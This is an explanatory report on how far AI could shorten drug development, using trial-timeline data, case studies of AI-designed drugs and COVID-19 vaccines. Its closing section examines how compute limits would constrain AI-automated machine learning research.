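Estimates of the time from first human trial to approval range from about seven years to more than ten. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) found a median of 8.3 years from FDA review documents in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*. *Breast cancer drugs* gives 7.8 years for breast cancer and 6.9 for other cancers, counting from the application to begin human testing. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives a median of 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs, but this runs only from the first trial to the application for approval and leaves out the review. The 10.5 years in the first table is an average, and a few very slow projects raise an average more than a median.

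The phases also overlap, so adding their lengths can greatly overstate the total time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 5.4, 5.4 and 2.7 years for the three phases of a typical rare-disease drug. These add up to 13.5 years, but the whole path takes 7.2 years.

The median development time reached 10 years in 2025, which is among the highest figures (IQVIA, 2026). *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive for Applied Clinical Trials, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so development seems to have slowed by more than a year in 2025. However, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reported 9.3 years for 2024, so a change of a few months from one year to the next may only reflect an update to the database.

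All these figures describe drugs that won approval. They say nothing about the years that companies spend on the drugs that fail.

### Delays set by organisation and rules

Of the delays within a trial that people might shorten, patient recruitment is the largest. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to the same IQVIA executive, and it takes longest in cancer trials. Narrow entry rules are one reason. An article on Clinical Trials Arena, which promotes better trial design to drug companies, cites a study of 326 lung cancer patients in which about 80% failed to qualify for two particular trials. If recruitment falls behind, the company often rewrites the rules mid-trial, which causes further delays. For a rare disease, better organisation cannot increase the number of patients.

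Each hospital or clinic also needs ethics approval and staff training before it can enrol its first patient. After the last patient's final visit, staff have to find and correct errors in the data before anyone analyses it. This work is growing, as a typical phase 2 trial now collects 2.2 million data points, up from 378,000 ten years earlier, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021).

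The same article describes the gaps between phases, which the industry calls white space. Researchers at Tufts University studied 377 drugs approved between 2008 and 2018. Among those that had not gone through a faster review, 82% had a gap, averaging 17 months, between the end of phase 2 and the start of the main phase 3 trials. In the other 18%, the two phases overlapped. The average gap grew from 12 months for drugs approved in 2008–13 to 21.6 months for those approved in 2014–18.

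Company executives gave the Tufts researchers several reasons for the gaps. Companies exchange drafts with regulators, sometimes asking for more advice than they need, and one company said this alone took four to five months. Colleagues disagree about key decisions, or find that phase 2 collected the wrong data for choosing a dose. Manufacturing may also not be ready, since producing the final form of a complicated drug in large quantities can take months or years. Faster decisions would not eliminate this last delay, because it comes partly from chemistry and engineering.

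IQVIA adds up the gaps between trial phases across a whole programme. According to Roland, the total fell from a peak of 32 months in 2022 to 17 months in 2024. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that it then grew by three months in 2025. Aitken's slides show that trials became shorter between 2014–18 and 2019–23, but longer gaps before the next phase used up some of the time saved.

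Companies also have a good reason to wait for phase 2 results before paying for phase 3. Only 28% of programmes pass phase 2, so paying earlier would waste the money about 72% of the time. Companies could still prepare the paperwork and choose hospitals in advance, which costs much less. They can therefore cheaply remove only part of the gap between the two phases.

Regulation and manufacturing can be the main reasons a particular drug takes so long. Oritavancin, an antibiotic for skin infections, won European approval in 2015, 223 months (about 19 years) after its development in people began. That was the longest time in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of European approvals. The drug's makers had to change the manufacturing process several times, and one company withdrew an application it had made in 2008.

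Faster reviews have not shortened the whole path by much. Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009) reported that the FDA had cut its average approval time to 1.1 years by 2005–07, but longer trials kept total development time at around eight years. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs took a median of 85.2 months from the application to begin human testing to approval, and the review took six of those months. An instant review would have made that path only about 1.08 times as fast.

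### Delays set by biology

Clinical trials involve some unavoidable waiting. In phase 1, doctors usually give a low dose to a few volunteers and watch for side effects before giving a higher one to the next group. Later trials also have to be large enough to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm takes a year to develop, a six-month trial will miss it however many patients it has.

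The longest wait is often for the outcome itself. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that individual trials lasted 3.9 years on average for a group of mostly cancer drugs, but 1.1 years for eye and ear drugs.

A cancer trial that measures survival has to wait for patients to die, because the evidence comes from the deaths and not from the number of patients. Suppose half the patients get the new drug and h is their death rate divided by the death rate of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the trial needs about

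D = 31.4 / (ln h)²

deaths, where ln is the natural logarithm. Say the median patient lives 12 months on the old treatment and 16 on the new one, and the death rate in each group stays constant. Then h is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 deaths. If it recruits 600 patients evenly over 16 months, the 380th death comes about 29 months after the first patient joins, more than a year after the last one does.

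If AI found all 600 patients on the first day, the 380th death would come after about 20 months, a speedup of about 1.4x. Recruitment took 16 months, but removing it would save less than nine, because patients who joined early were already being followed while others were still joining.

The remaining 20 months are not entirely fixed by biology either. A trial with more patients reaches the required number of deaths sooner. If this one recruited at the original pace but didn't stop at 600, it would reach 380 deaths after about 24 months, with about 900 patients enrolled. A better drug would make a much larger difference. If the new treatment doubled median survival to 24 months, the trial would need only about 65 deaths and would reach that number within ten months, although regulators might want to follow the patients for longer to check safety. Choosing patients well can have a similar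 effect, because the drug then works better in those who take it. *An appraisal of drug development timelines* found that cancer drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 for other cancer drugs. The drugs may have differed in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the marker.

Alzheimer's disease is slow in a different way. Patients get worse over years, and doctors measure this with scores for memory and everyday tasks that vary a lot from one patient to the next. Suppose untreated patients lose 0.1 points a month and a drug slows the loss by a quarter. After six months the two groups differ by 0.15 points, and after 18 months by 0.45. If the standard deviation of patients' changes is two points, the trial needs

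N = 31.4 × (2 / difference)²

patients in total for the same 80% chance. Cutting the difference to a third multiplies the number of patients by nine. The next table shows how long the whole trial takes, from the first patient joining to the last one finishing, at two rates of recruitment.

| Treatment time per patient | Patients needed | Whole trial at 50 recruits a month | Whole trial at 200 recruits a month |
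|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5,580 | 118 months | 34 months |
| 12 months | 1,400 | 40 months | 19 months |
| 18 months | 620 | 30 months | 21 months |
| 24 months | 350 | 31 months | 26 months |

At 50 recruits a month, the fastest of these designs treats each patient for 18 months. A shorter treatment would need so many more patients that the trial would take longer. At 200 a month, the fastest design treats each patient for 12 months, and the trial takes 19 months instead of 30. Faster recruitment therefore shortens the "biological" wait as well as the organisational one, and an estimate that treats the two delays separately will understate the time saved. The example overstates how long trials with short treatments would take, since patients' scores would probably spread out less in six months than in 24. It also ignores patients who drop out. A trial to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy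 people would take longer still, because researchers would have to wait for some of them to fall ill.

The wait for trial results can be very short when the outcomes being measured are common. The median development time in the European study of infectious diseases was 7.3 years, but two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months. Infections were so frequent during the pandemic that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare. Companies and regulators also worked with unusual urgency, so it is unclear from this case how much of the usual delay is organisational.

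### A 12-year path

If a drug needs four years of work before human testing and eight years of trials and review, an AI that halves the first four years cuts the total from twelve years to ten, a speedup of 1.2x. Eliminating those four years entirely would give a speedup of 1.5x, the maximum for any tool that works only on the early steps. Halving is at the optimistic end of current estimates. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite industry reports that AI cuts the time and cost of work up to the animal-testing stage by 25% to 50%. A 25% cut would save one year, a speedup of 1.09x, the same as in the AlphaFold example.

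The answer changes if idle time between phases also counts as removable. Suppose two of the eight years are idle, which is between the roughly 20 months that IQVIA's figures imply for 2025 and the 32 months for 2022.

| What goes | Years left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the early work | 10 | 1.2x |
| All of the early work | 8 | 1.5x |
| The idle time only | 10 | 1.2x |
| Half of the early work and all the idle time | 8 | 1.5x |
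| All of the early work and all the idle time | 6 | 2x |

Removing the gaps would help as much as doubling the speed of the laboratory. It would need no new science, although gaps from manufacturing or sensible caution would remain. Some people in the industry think far more time is idle than this. In pharmaphorum's *Leveraging AI agents to eliminate ‘white space’ in clinical trials*, an executive at Medable, which sells software for running trials, cites a figure of 45% of development time but doesn't name the study. If 45% of the eight years were idle, removing that time and the early work would leave 4.4 years, a speedup of 2.7x. The published measurements don't support so large a share.

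The speedup also depends on how long the early work takes. The estimate of five to six years just to find a candidate suggests that it could take six years rather than four. The whole path would then take 14 years, and removing the early work would speed it up 1.75x.

The maximum speedup is much higher if we also count the science behind the drug. According to *Timelines of translational science*, the median time from the beginning of research on a drug's underlying technology to its first approval was 36 years. Clinical trials started after a median of 29 years and took another eight (medians needn't add up exactly). Removing all the time before the trials would give a speedup of 4.5x, and halving that time would give about 1.7x. But those 29 years include decades of laboratory experiments by many groups, which would be harder to halve with AI than one company's search for a molecule.

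## AI-designed drugs and the ways to shorten trials

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by September 2026. The two leading candidates are rentosertib, for a lung disease, and zasocitinib, for psoriasis. Chemists found rentosertib unusually fast, but its human trials are taking about as long as other drugs' trials. Zasocitinib has done well in large trials and may win approval early in 2027. Faster discovery alone can't shorten drug development by much, so the larger savings have to come from fewer failures or shorter trials. The COVID-19 vaccines show how short trials can be when several conditions are favourable.

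### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and median survival is three to four years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed rentosertib. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how the company's software chose a drug target in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The software combined measurements from patients' tissue with papers, grant applications and records of earlier trials, then ranked proteins by their likely role in the disease. The team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and favoured ones that few people had studied, and the kinase TNIK ranked first.

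A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. The early molecules bound tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they dissolved poorly, so the team altered them. The team chose a candidate for formal safety testing about 18 months after the discovery of the target.

The size of the speedup depends on the comparison. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the 18 months with a norm of at least five to six years, a speedup of more than 3x. Insilico's own scientists, in Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, put the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years, which implies only 1.7x to 2.7x. TNIK was also a fairly convenient target, since other groups had already published its structure and two molecules that block it. Quoted times can leave out some of the work. Critics of an earlier AI design project, on a kinase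 called DDR1, objected that its well-known timeline excluded the time spent developing the model, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

Human testing has been much slower. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* dates the first trial to 2021. Insilico Medicine dosed the first phase 3 patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Approval would then come eight or nine years after the first human trial, close to the median of 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found for new drugs in general. If AI cut the early work from 5.5 years to 1.5, and trials and review take eight years either way, the total time falls from 13.5 years to 9.5, a speedup of 1.4x.

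The evidence that rentosertib works is still limited. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure was safety. Depending on the schedule, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo.

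Those averages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 ml for the once-daily 60 mg group and −116 to 76 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, with a range from about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could explain it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. The phase 3 trial, with 320 patients treated for 52 weeks at 47 Chinese centres, should settle whether the difference is real.

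### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a daily pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. The Japanese drug company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Two phase 3 trials enrolled a total of 1,801 psoriasis patients. Takeda reports that after 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and 30% to 32% on an older pill, apremilast.

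In a separate trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks. This was over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Sotyktu also blocks TYK2, so the target was already known to work. The result is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a proven target, but it doesn't show whether AI can find new targets. How much AI contributed is also unclear. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the label "AI-discovered" can cover anything from a filter applied late in a project to a molecule that a program generated from scratch.

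In 2026, the FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review. Its decision is due in the first quarter of 2027, more than four years after Takeda bought the drug.

### Success rates in phases 1 and 2

AI could also bring drugs sooner by reducing the number that fail. The main study, by Jayatunga and colleagues, collected 75 compounds that more than 100 AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the study's percentages. The table shows these figures beside the two industry rates from the previous section.

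| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | Citeline | IQVIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 47% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28% | 39% |
| Both phases | 35% | 13% | 20% |

The phase 1 result is hard to attribute to luck, since the 95% confidence interval for 21 successes out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%. The phase 2 interval runs from 12% to 74%, so we can conclude almost nothing from that result. Ten ordinary drugs with Citeline's 28% pass rate would do at least as well about 30% of the time. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a phase 2 success rate of 40% for AI companies against an average of 29%, but that comparison is also based on ten completed trials.

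The sample is also selective, because companies choose what to disclose and tend to publicise successes. AI companies have also favoured targets that other drugs had already validated. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Andreas Bender, who studies AI in drug discovery, that drugs aimed at familiar biology run into fewer safety problems no matter how chemists design them. The high phase 1 success rate may therefore partly reflect a cautious choice of targets.

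Some AI-discovered drugs have failed in the same ways as other drugs. Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its lead programme in 2025 when early signs of benefit didn't last (Santoro, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that development of another drug, DSP-1181, ended after phase 1 even though the drug appeared safe. MedCity News (2023) reported earlier disappointments in eczema, schizophrenia and cancer.

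Boston Consulting Group, which did the Jayatunga analysis, estimates that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if phase 3 success rates stay at their historical level. Santoro replies that the whole gain comes in phase 1, where a study costs about $4 million, compared with $13 million in phase 2 and $20 million or more in phase 3.

The same objection applies to time. This estimate uses the average phase lengths from the previous section. If 50% of drugs pass phase 1, 40% phase 2, 60% phase 3 and 90% the final review, companies spend about 46 years on trials and review for each approved drug, counting the drugs that fail. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85% cuts this to 37 years, a 1.24x improvement. Raising the phase 2 rate by the same proportion, to 68%, cuts it to 30 years, a 1.52x improvement, because companies also run fewer of the long phase 2 trials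 on drugs that don't work.

### Amodei's claim and the replies

Dario Amodei makes the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicts that once "powerful AI" exists, biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues quote this alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thinks the time to design a drug might fall from years to months or even weeks. They add that the heads of AI companies have a financial reason to be optimistic, because bold timelines attract investors.

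Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because many of the drugs tested barely work, and a small benefit takes many patients and a long time to detect. Drugs that work very well should get through much faster, and he cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example. If a trial programme took about a year and many ran at once, scientists could learn from several rounds within a decade. His forecast depends heavily on trials being that short. If they took eight years, a drug designed in the first year would reach patients in the ninth, and few lessons from it would arrive in time to improve the next one.

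Zasocitinib is a useful test of this argument because its effect is large. A trial with about a dozen patients on the drug and a dozen on placebo would probably have been enough to show that it clears skin. Takeda submitted data on nearly 3,000 patients and is following some of them for up to three years. Trials also have to compare a drug with existing treatments and look for rare harms, which takes thousands of people. A more effective drug therefore shortens the search for a benefit but not the search for harms.

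Drug developers mostly raise a different objection, that AI has improved the wrong step. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) summarises an analysis he wrote with Bender, Jack Scannell and others. They modelled equal improvements at each stage of development and found that improving success in trials, especially phase 2, helped most. But most AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Databases already list more than a million such molecules, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

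Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks drug development is mainly held back by a lack of knowledge about what causes disease. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, and the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. She warns that an AI that designs molecules for poorly understood biology may mostly produce failures faster. She expects AI to transform medicine once scientists have measured much more human biology. Her company's business is built on that view, so she isn't neutral.

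Rentosertib matters to this dispute because its makers used AI to choose both the molecule and its target, TNIK. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, so the lead investigator overstates the novelty in saying that nobody had previously linked it to fibrosis. But nobody had tested a drug against TNIK in this disease. If phase 3 succeeds, rentosertib will be an example of AI helping with the hard part, choosing the target. One success would still be little evidence of how often AI chooses well.

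### Measuring a result sooner

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes earlier than the outcome patients care about. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial, for example, measures the loss of lung capacity over a year rather than survival, which would take longer to measure.

Cancer trials often track tumour growth instead of deaths. In the previous section's example, a trial of 600 patients needed 380 deaths and took about 29 months to reach them. If tumours typically start growing again after six months on the old treatment and eight on the new one, the trial would reach 380 cases of renewed growth in about 19 months. Saving those ten months makes the trial 1.5x faster, but a ten-year programme only about 1.1x faster.

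A stand-in measure can mislead, because a drug may improve it without helping patients. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although the evidence that it slowed memory loss was disputed. Its manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial that was meant to settle the dispute.

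Finding a reliable stand-in is slow for the same reason that trials are, because scientists have to collect both the early measure and the later outcome from many patients to show that one predicts the other. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measures at the drug company Merck, recalls that his colleagues needed a lot of validation before they would stop a programme because of one, and says regulators ask for far more. Scannell adds that a company that validates a new measure also helps its competitors, who can use it without paying for the work, so public funders and disease charities may have to pay for much of the validation. AI might suggest promising measures from existing records, but it can't supply outcomes that nobody has recorded yet.

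### Shared trials, adaptive trials and deliberate infection

Several drugs can share one comparison group. Testing four drugs separately, with 300 patients on each drug and 300 on placebo, takes 2,400 patients. One trial with a shared placebo group takes 1,500, so at the same pace of recruitment it enrolls all its patients 1.6 times as fast. Keeping such a trial running permanently also saves the months otherwise spent finding hospitals and writing rules for each new drug. Britain's RECOVERY trial began recruiting COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and tested several treatments in the same hospitals. By mid-June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It measured deaths within 28 days, so the same design would have taken much longer for a disease that progresses slowly.

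Adaptive trials change as results come in, following rules that researchers set in advance. They may drop a dose that isn't working or stop early if the benefit is already clear. Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false success. If researchers check a useless drug's results five times during a trial at the usual 5% significance level, they will find one about 14% of the time, so they have to require stronger evidence at each look. This reduces the time saved when the benefit is modest.

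For some infections, researchers can shorten trials by deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to fall ill. The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 largely because of a trial in which vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers drank the bacteria, some of them just ten days after their dose. This is ethical only where doctors can treat the infection reliably or the risk to healthy young adults is very low. Such trials also reveal little about older or sicker people, and a few dozen volunteers are too few to show a rare harm. Britain began deliberately infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in March 2021, about three months after it started vaccinating the public.

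### Recruitment and paperwork

Shaywitz expects AI to help find patients, choose hospitals, draft documents for regulators and manage data. He considers these gains worthwhile, but doctors still have to treat patients and follow them long enough to see how the disease progresses.

Rentosertib's schedule gives an idea of the gain. Each patient takes the drug for a year. If the regulator's review takes another year and the whole final stage lasts three to four years, then recruiting patients, cleaning data and preparing the application would take one to two years. AI that halved that time would save six months to a year, a speedup of 1.2x to 1.3x for the final stage. It might save similar amounts in earlier phases.

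### How the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and within days Moderna and US government scientists had settled the design of a vaccine. The FDA authorised it on 18 December 2020. Design took about 1% of the time from sequence to authorisation, so designing the vaccine instantly would not have made it available noticeably sooner.

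| Moderna's vaccine in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|
| From the final design to the first volunteer (13 January to 16 March) | 63 |
| From the first volunteer to the start of phase 3 (27 July) | 133 |
| From the start of phase 3 to its first results (16 November) | 112 |
| From the first results to authorisation (18 December) | 32 |

The quick design depended on slow earlier research. Scientists studying related coronaviruses had already learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and others had spent decades on delivering genetic instructions into cells. A vaccine against an unfamiliar kind of virus would have needed some similar research first.

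Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Moderna began testing its vaccine in people while animal studies were still under way, and started phase 2 before phase 1 had finished. Pfizer and BioNTech merged phases 2 and 3 into one trial of more than 40,000 people. Regulators examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The companies did not skip any phase, and their phase 3 trials were much larger than most.

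Governments reduced the financial risk that usually makes companies wait between phases. The American government paid for much of Moderna's development and ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. It also promised to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer if the FDA authorised them, though Pfizer itself bore the risk of failure. Factories could therefore start production during the trials. Failed vaccines would have wasted billions of dollars, but a longer pandemic would have cost far more. Few ordinary drugs could justify spending that much before the trial results are known.

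The pandemic also made the trials quick. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, and these trials needed roughly 150 cases. Moderna gave a placebo to about 15,000 people. If 0.5% of them fall ill each month, close to the rate in its trial, the placebo group produces 75 cases a month and the trial reaches 150 in two months. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 20 months. The vaccine's strength helped as well by making the benefit obvious. In the final count, 185 of Moderna's 196 cases were in the placebo group.

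The trials still had to wait, because the FDA wanted half the participants to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose. Authorisation was for emergency use, and Pfizer's vaccine didn't receive full approval until August 2021, about 19 months after the sequence appeared. Although the trials were large, they missed a rare side effect, an inflammation of the heart that mostly affects young men. Doctors noticed it only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

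Companies could use overlapping phases and rolling reviews for other drugs if someone paid for the risk, but they can't reproduce the infection rate. A lung fibrosis trial would still need a year of treatment, and a vaccine trial for a rare infection might need several years to collect enough cases.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms mostly shorten the regulators' part of the process. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, which aims to cut review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. Cutting review from ten months to two would make a 12-year path about 1.06x faster. One of the first approvals, in December 2025, was for American production of Augmentin, and the review took about two months. Doctors have prescribed this antibiotic for decades, so its review is weak evidence of how quickly the agency can safely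 judge a new drug.

In April 2025 the FDA also said it would phase out the animal tests it requires for antibody drugs, replacing them with computer models and tests on human cells. In February 2026 its leaders announced that the default for approval would be one strong trial with supporting evidence, instead of two. This should cost less and require fewer patients, but it should save less time than one might expect, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. Takeda, for example, reported success in both of its zasocitinib trials in the same month. A single trial would finish sooner only if it could recruit the patients and hospitals that the second one would have used.

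Other countries have tried to shorten the wait before a trial starts. Britain set a target in 2025 to cut the time it takes to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150, and China began offering decisions on some trial applications within 30 working days, half the usual limit. If meeting Britain's target saved 100 days before each of three phases, and nothing else delayed the trials, a drug would arrive about ten months earlier.

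These figures are targets, and the time a regulator takes is much easier to measure than the time a drug takes to develop. At the usual pace, a drug that entered phase 1 under the new rules in 2026 would reach an approval decision in the mid-2030s. Until then, shorter reviews and set-up times will be the main evidence of the rules' effect, and companies could lose the time saved if recruitment slows or the gaps between phases grow.

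## Machine learning research when computing power for experiments is scarce

AI companies need chips to test their ideas, rather than patients or animals. Machine learning researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, and a large trial can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If AI did all the thinking and coding, progress would depend on how much it could learn from a limited amount of computing power, or compute. Estimates of the resulting speedup range from 2x to 2,000x, and the disagreement is mostly about whether better thinking can make up for scarce experiments.

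### Why training runs are the experiments

A language model contains billions of numbers. During a training run, chips process huge amounts of text and adjust these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Researchers look for ways to get a better model from the same compute, such as a new arrangement of the calculations or a better mix of data. They choose an idea, write the code, train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare them. If the change helps, they try it on larger models before including it in the final run. Other staff collect and clean data, write tests of the model's abilities, and check its safety.

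The trial runs serve as laboratory experiments because theory can't reliably predict which changes will help. Small trials don't always show this either. Researchers whom Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have abandoned it.

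*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. It also cites similar estimates for Chinese companies.

A more efficient algorithm lets machine learning researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Biology has no equivalent, because cells grow at their own pace. A company can also finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips, until the time the chips spend exchanging data cancels the gain.

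### Interviews with five researchers

In March 2024 Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies and asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company could then put 900 times as much thinking into research. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and it would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

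Each researcher first estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished one of the researcher's own projects that had lasted at least a month. They then estimated how quickly the company would make progress that would normally take three, ten and 30 years. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2x to 20x, and they stressed how unsure they were. By Amdahl's formula, a 2x speedup means that the copies couldn't shorten about half of the original time, and a 20x speedup means that they couldn't shorten about 5% of it.

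Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking would not speed up research enormously. Another said that the copies could improve many parts of training, including the data and the precision of the arithmetic, but that testing each improvement would still require compute.

The researchers expected small experiments to gain the most, because most of the work is writing the code. Large runs contain fewer bugs, since teams usually try them at a smaller scale first. The researchers disagreed about how much the copies would gain by choosing experiments better. One thought many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that found those more often would gain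 a lot.

In a ten-week project with six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of training runs, doing the thinking and coding 30x faster cuts the total to 4.2 weeks, a speedup of 2.4x. If the AI copies also avoid half of the runs, because those runs would have contained a subtle mistake or addressed the wrong question, the project takes 2.2 weeks, a speedup of 4.5x.

The sample is very small, just five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were answering a hypothetical question before AI agents could do much research engineering. One doubted the premise of fixed growth in compute, since a company with so many AI workers would have some of them earn money for more chips.

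### Can thinking replace compute?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that thinking and experiments are complements, so that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1 and extra thinking soon stops helping. They knew of no good estimate for AI research and borrowed one from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and machinery is about 0.7. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought put this figure into the CES function, with equal weights on thinking and compute. He found that unlimited thinking would make software progress (better algorithms, as opposed to more or better chips) only about 6x faster if compute stayed fixed.

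Davidson writes the elasticity as ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). The next table gives the speedup for several values when compute is fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10x the thinking | 1,000x | 100,000x | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | no limit |

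Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere between 2x and 100x. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so the ceiling would be at least about 30x. He offers several reasons:

- Most studies measure what happens within a year or so, and σ is higher over longer periods because factories reorganise around whatever is plentiful. AI workers that think very fast might reorganise in days.
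- The studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery changed by about 2x, but automated research would change it by many thousands.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI would also provide cleverer and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6x faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
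- A company needs only one good route around the compute limit, whether that is smaller experiments, better-designed ones or software that makes existing models more useful.

The first two are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, although they don't show whether it is too high or too low for AI research. Davidson also argues that a ceiling below 10x is implausible, given all the things that unlimited thinking could improve. This is an intuition about the question in dispute, and a sceptic can reject it. He says he wrote the piece quickly and could easily change his mind.

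Davidson adds that choosing −0.2 instead of 0 makes little difference early on, while AI labour is between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution. The table only partly supports him. The two values give similar speedups for 10x the thinking, but at 1,000x, −0.2 gives a 10x speedup and 0 gives 32x. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as algorithms improving so quickly that within a year a company's existing chips do the work of 100,000 times as many.

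A commenter on Davidson's piece objected that the way both sides use the formula assumes thinking and compute are in balance today. In a world with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob, someone using the manufacturing figure would conclude that billions of brilliant researchers could never work more than about six times as fast as Bob. Today's AI companies already work far faster than that.

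### The number of large experiments

The substitution argument changes if the scarce input is experiments instead of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the whole objection, because an automated company could increase both inputs without buying more chips.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are near-frontier ones, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't make more of these possible if the largest runs always use all the compute a company has. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. The number of researchers rose in the same period,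 so this is some evidence that more researchers can make up for having fewer large experiments.

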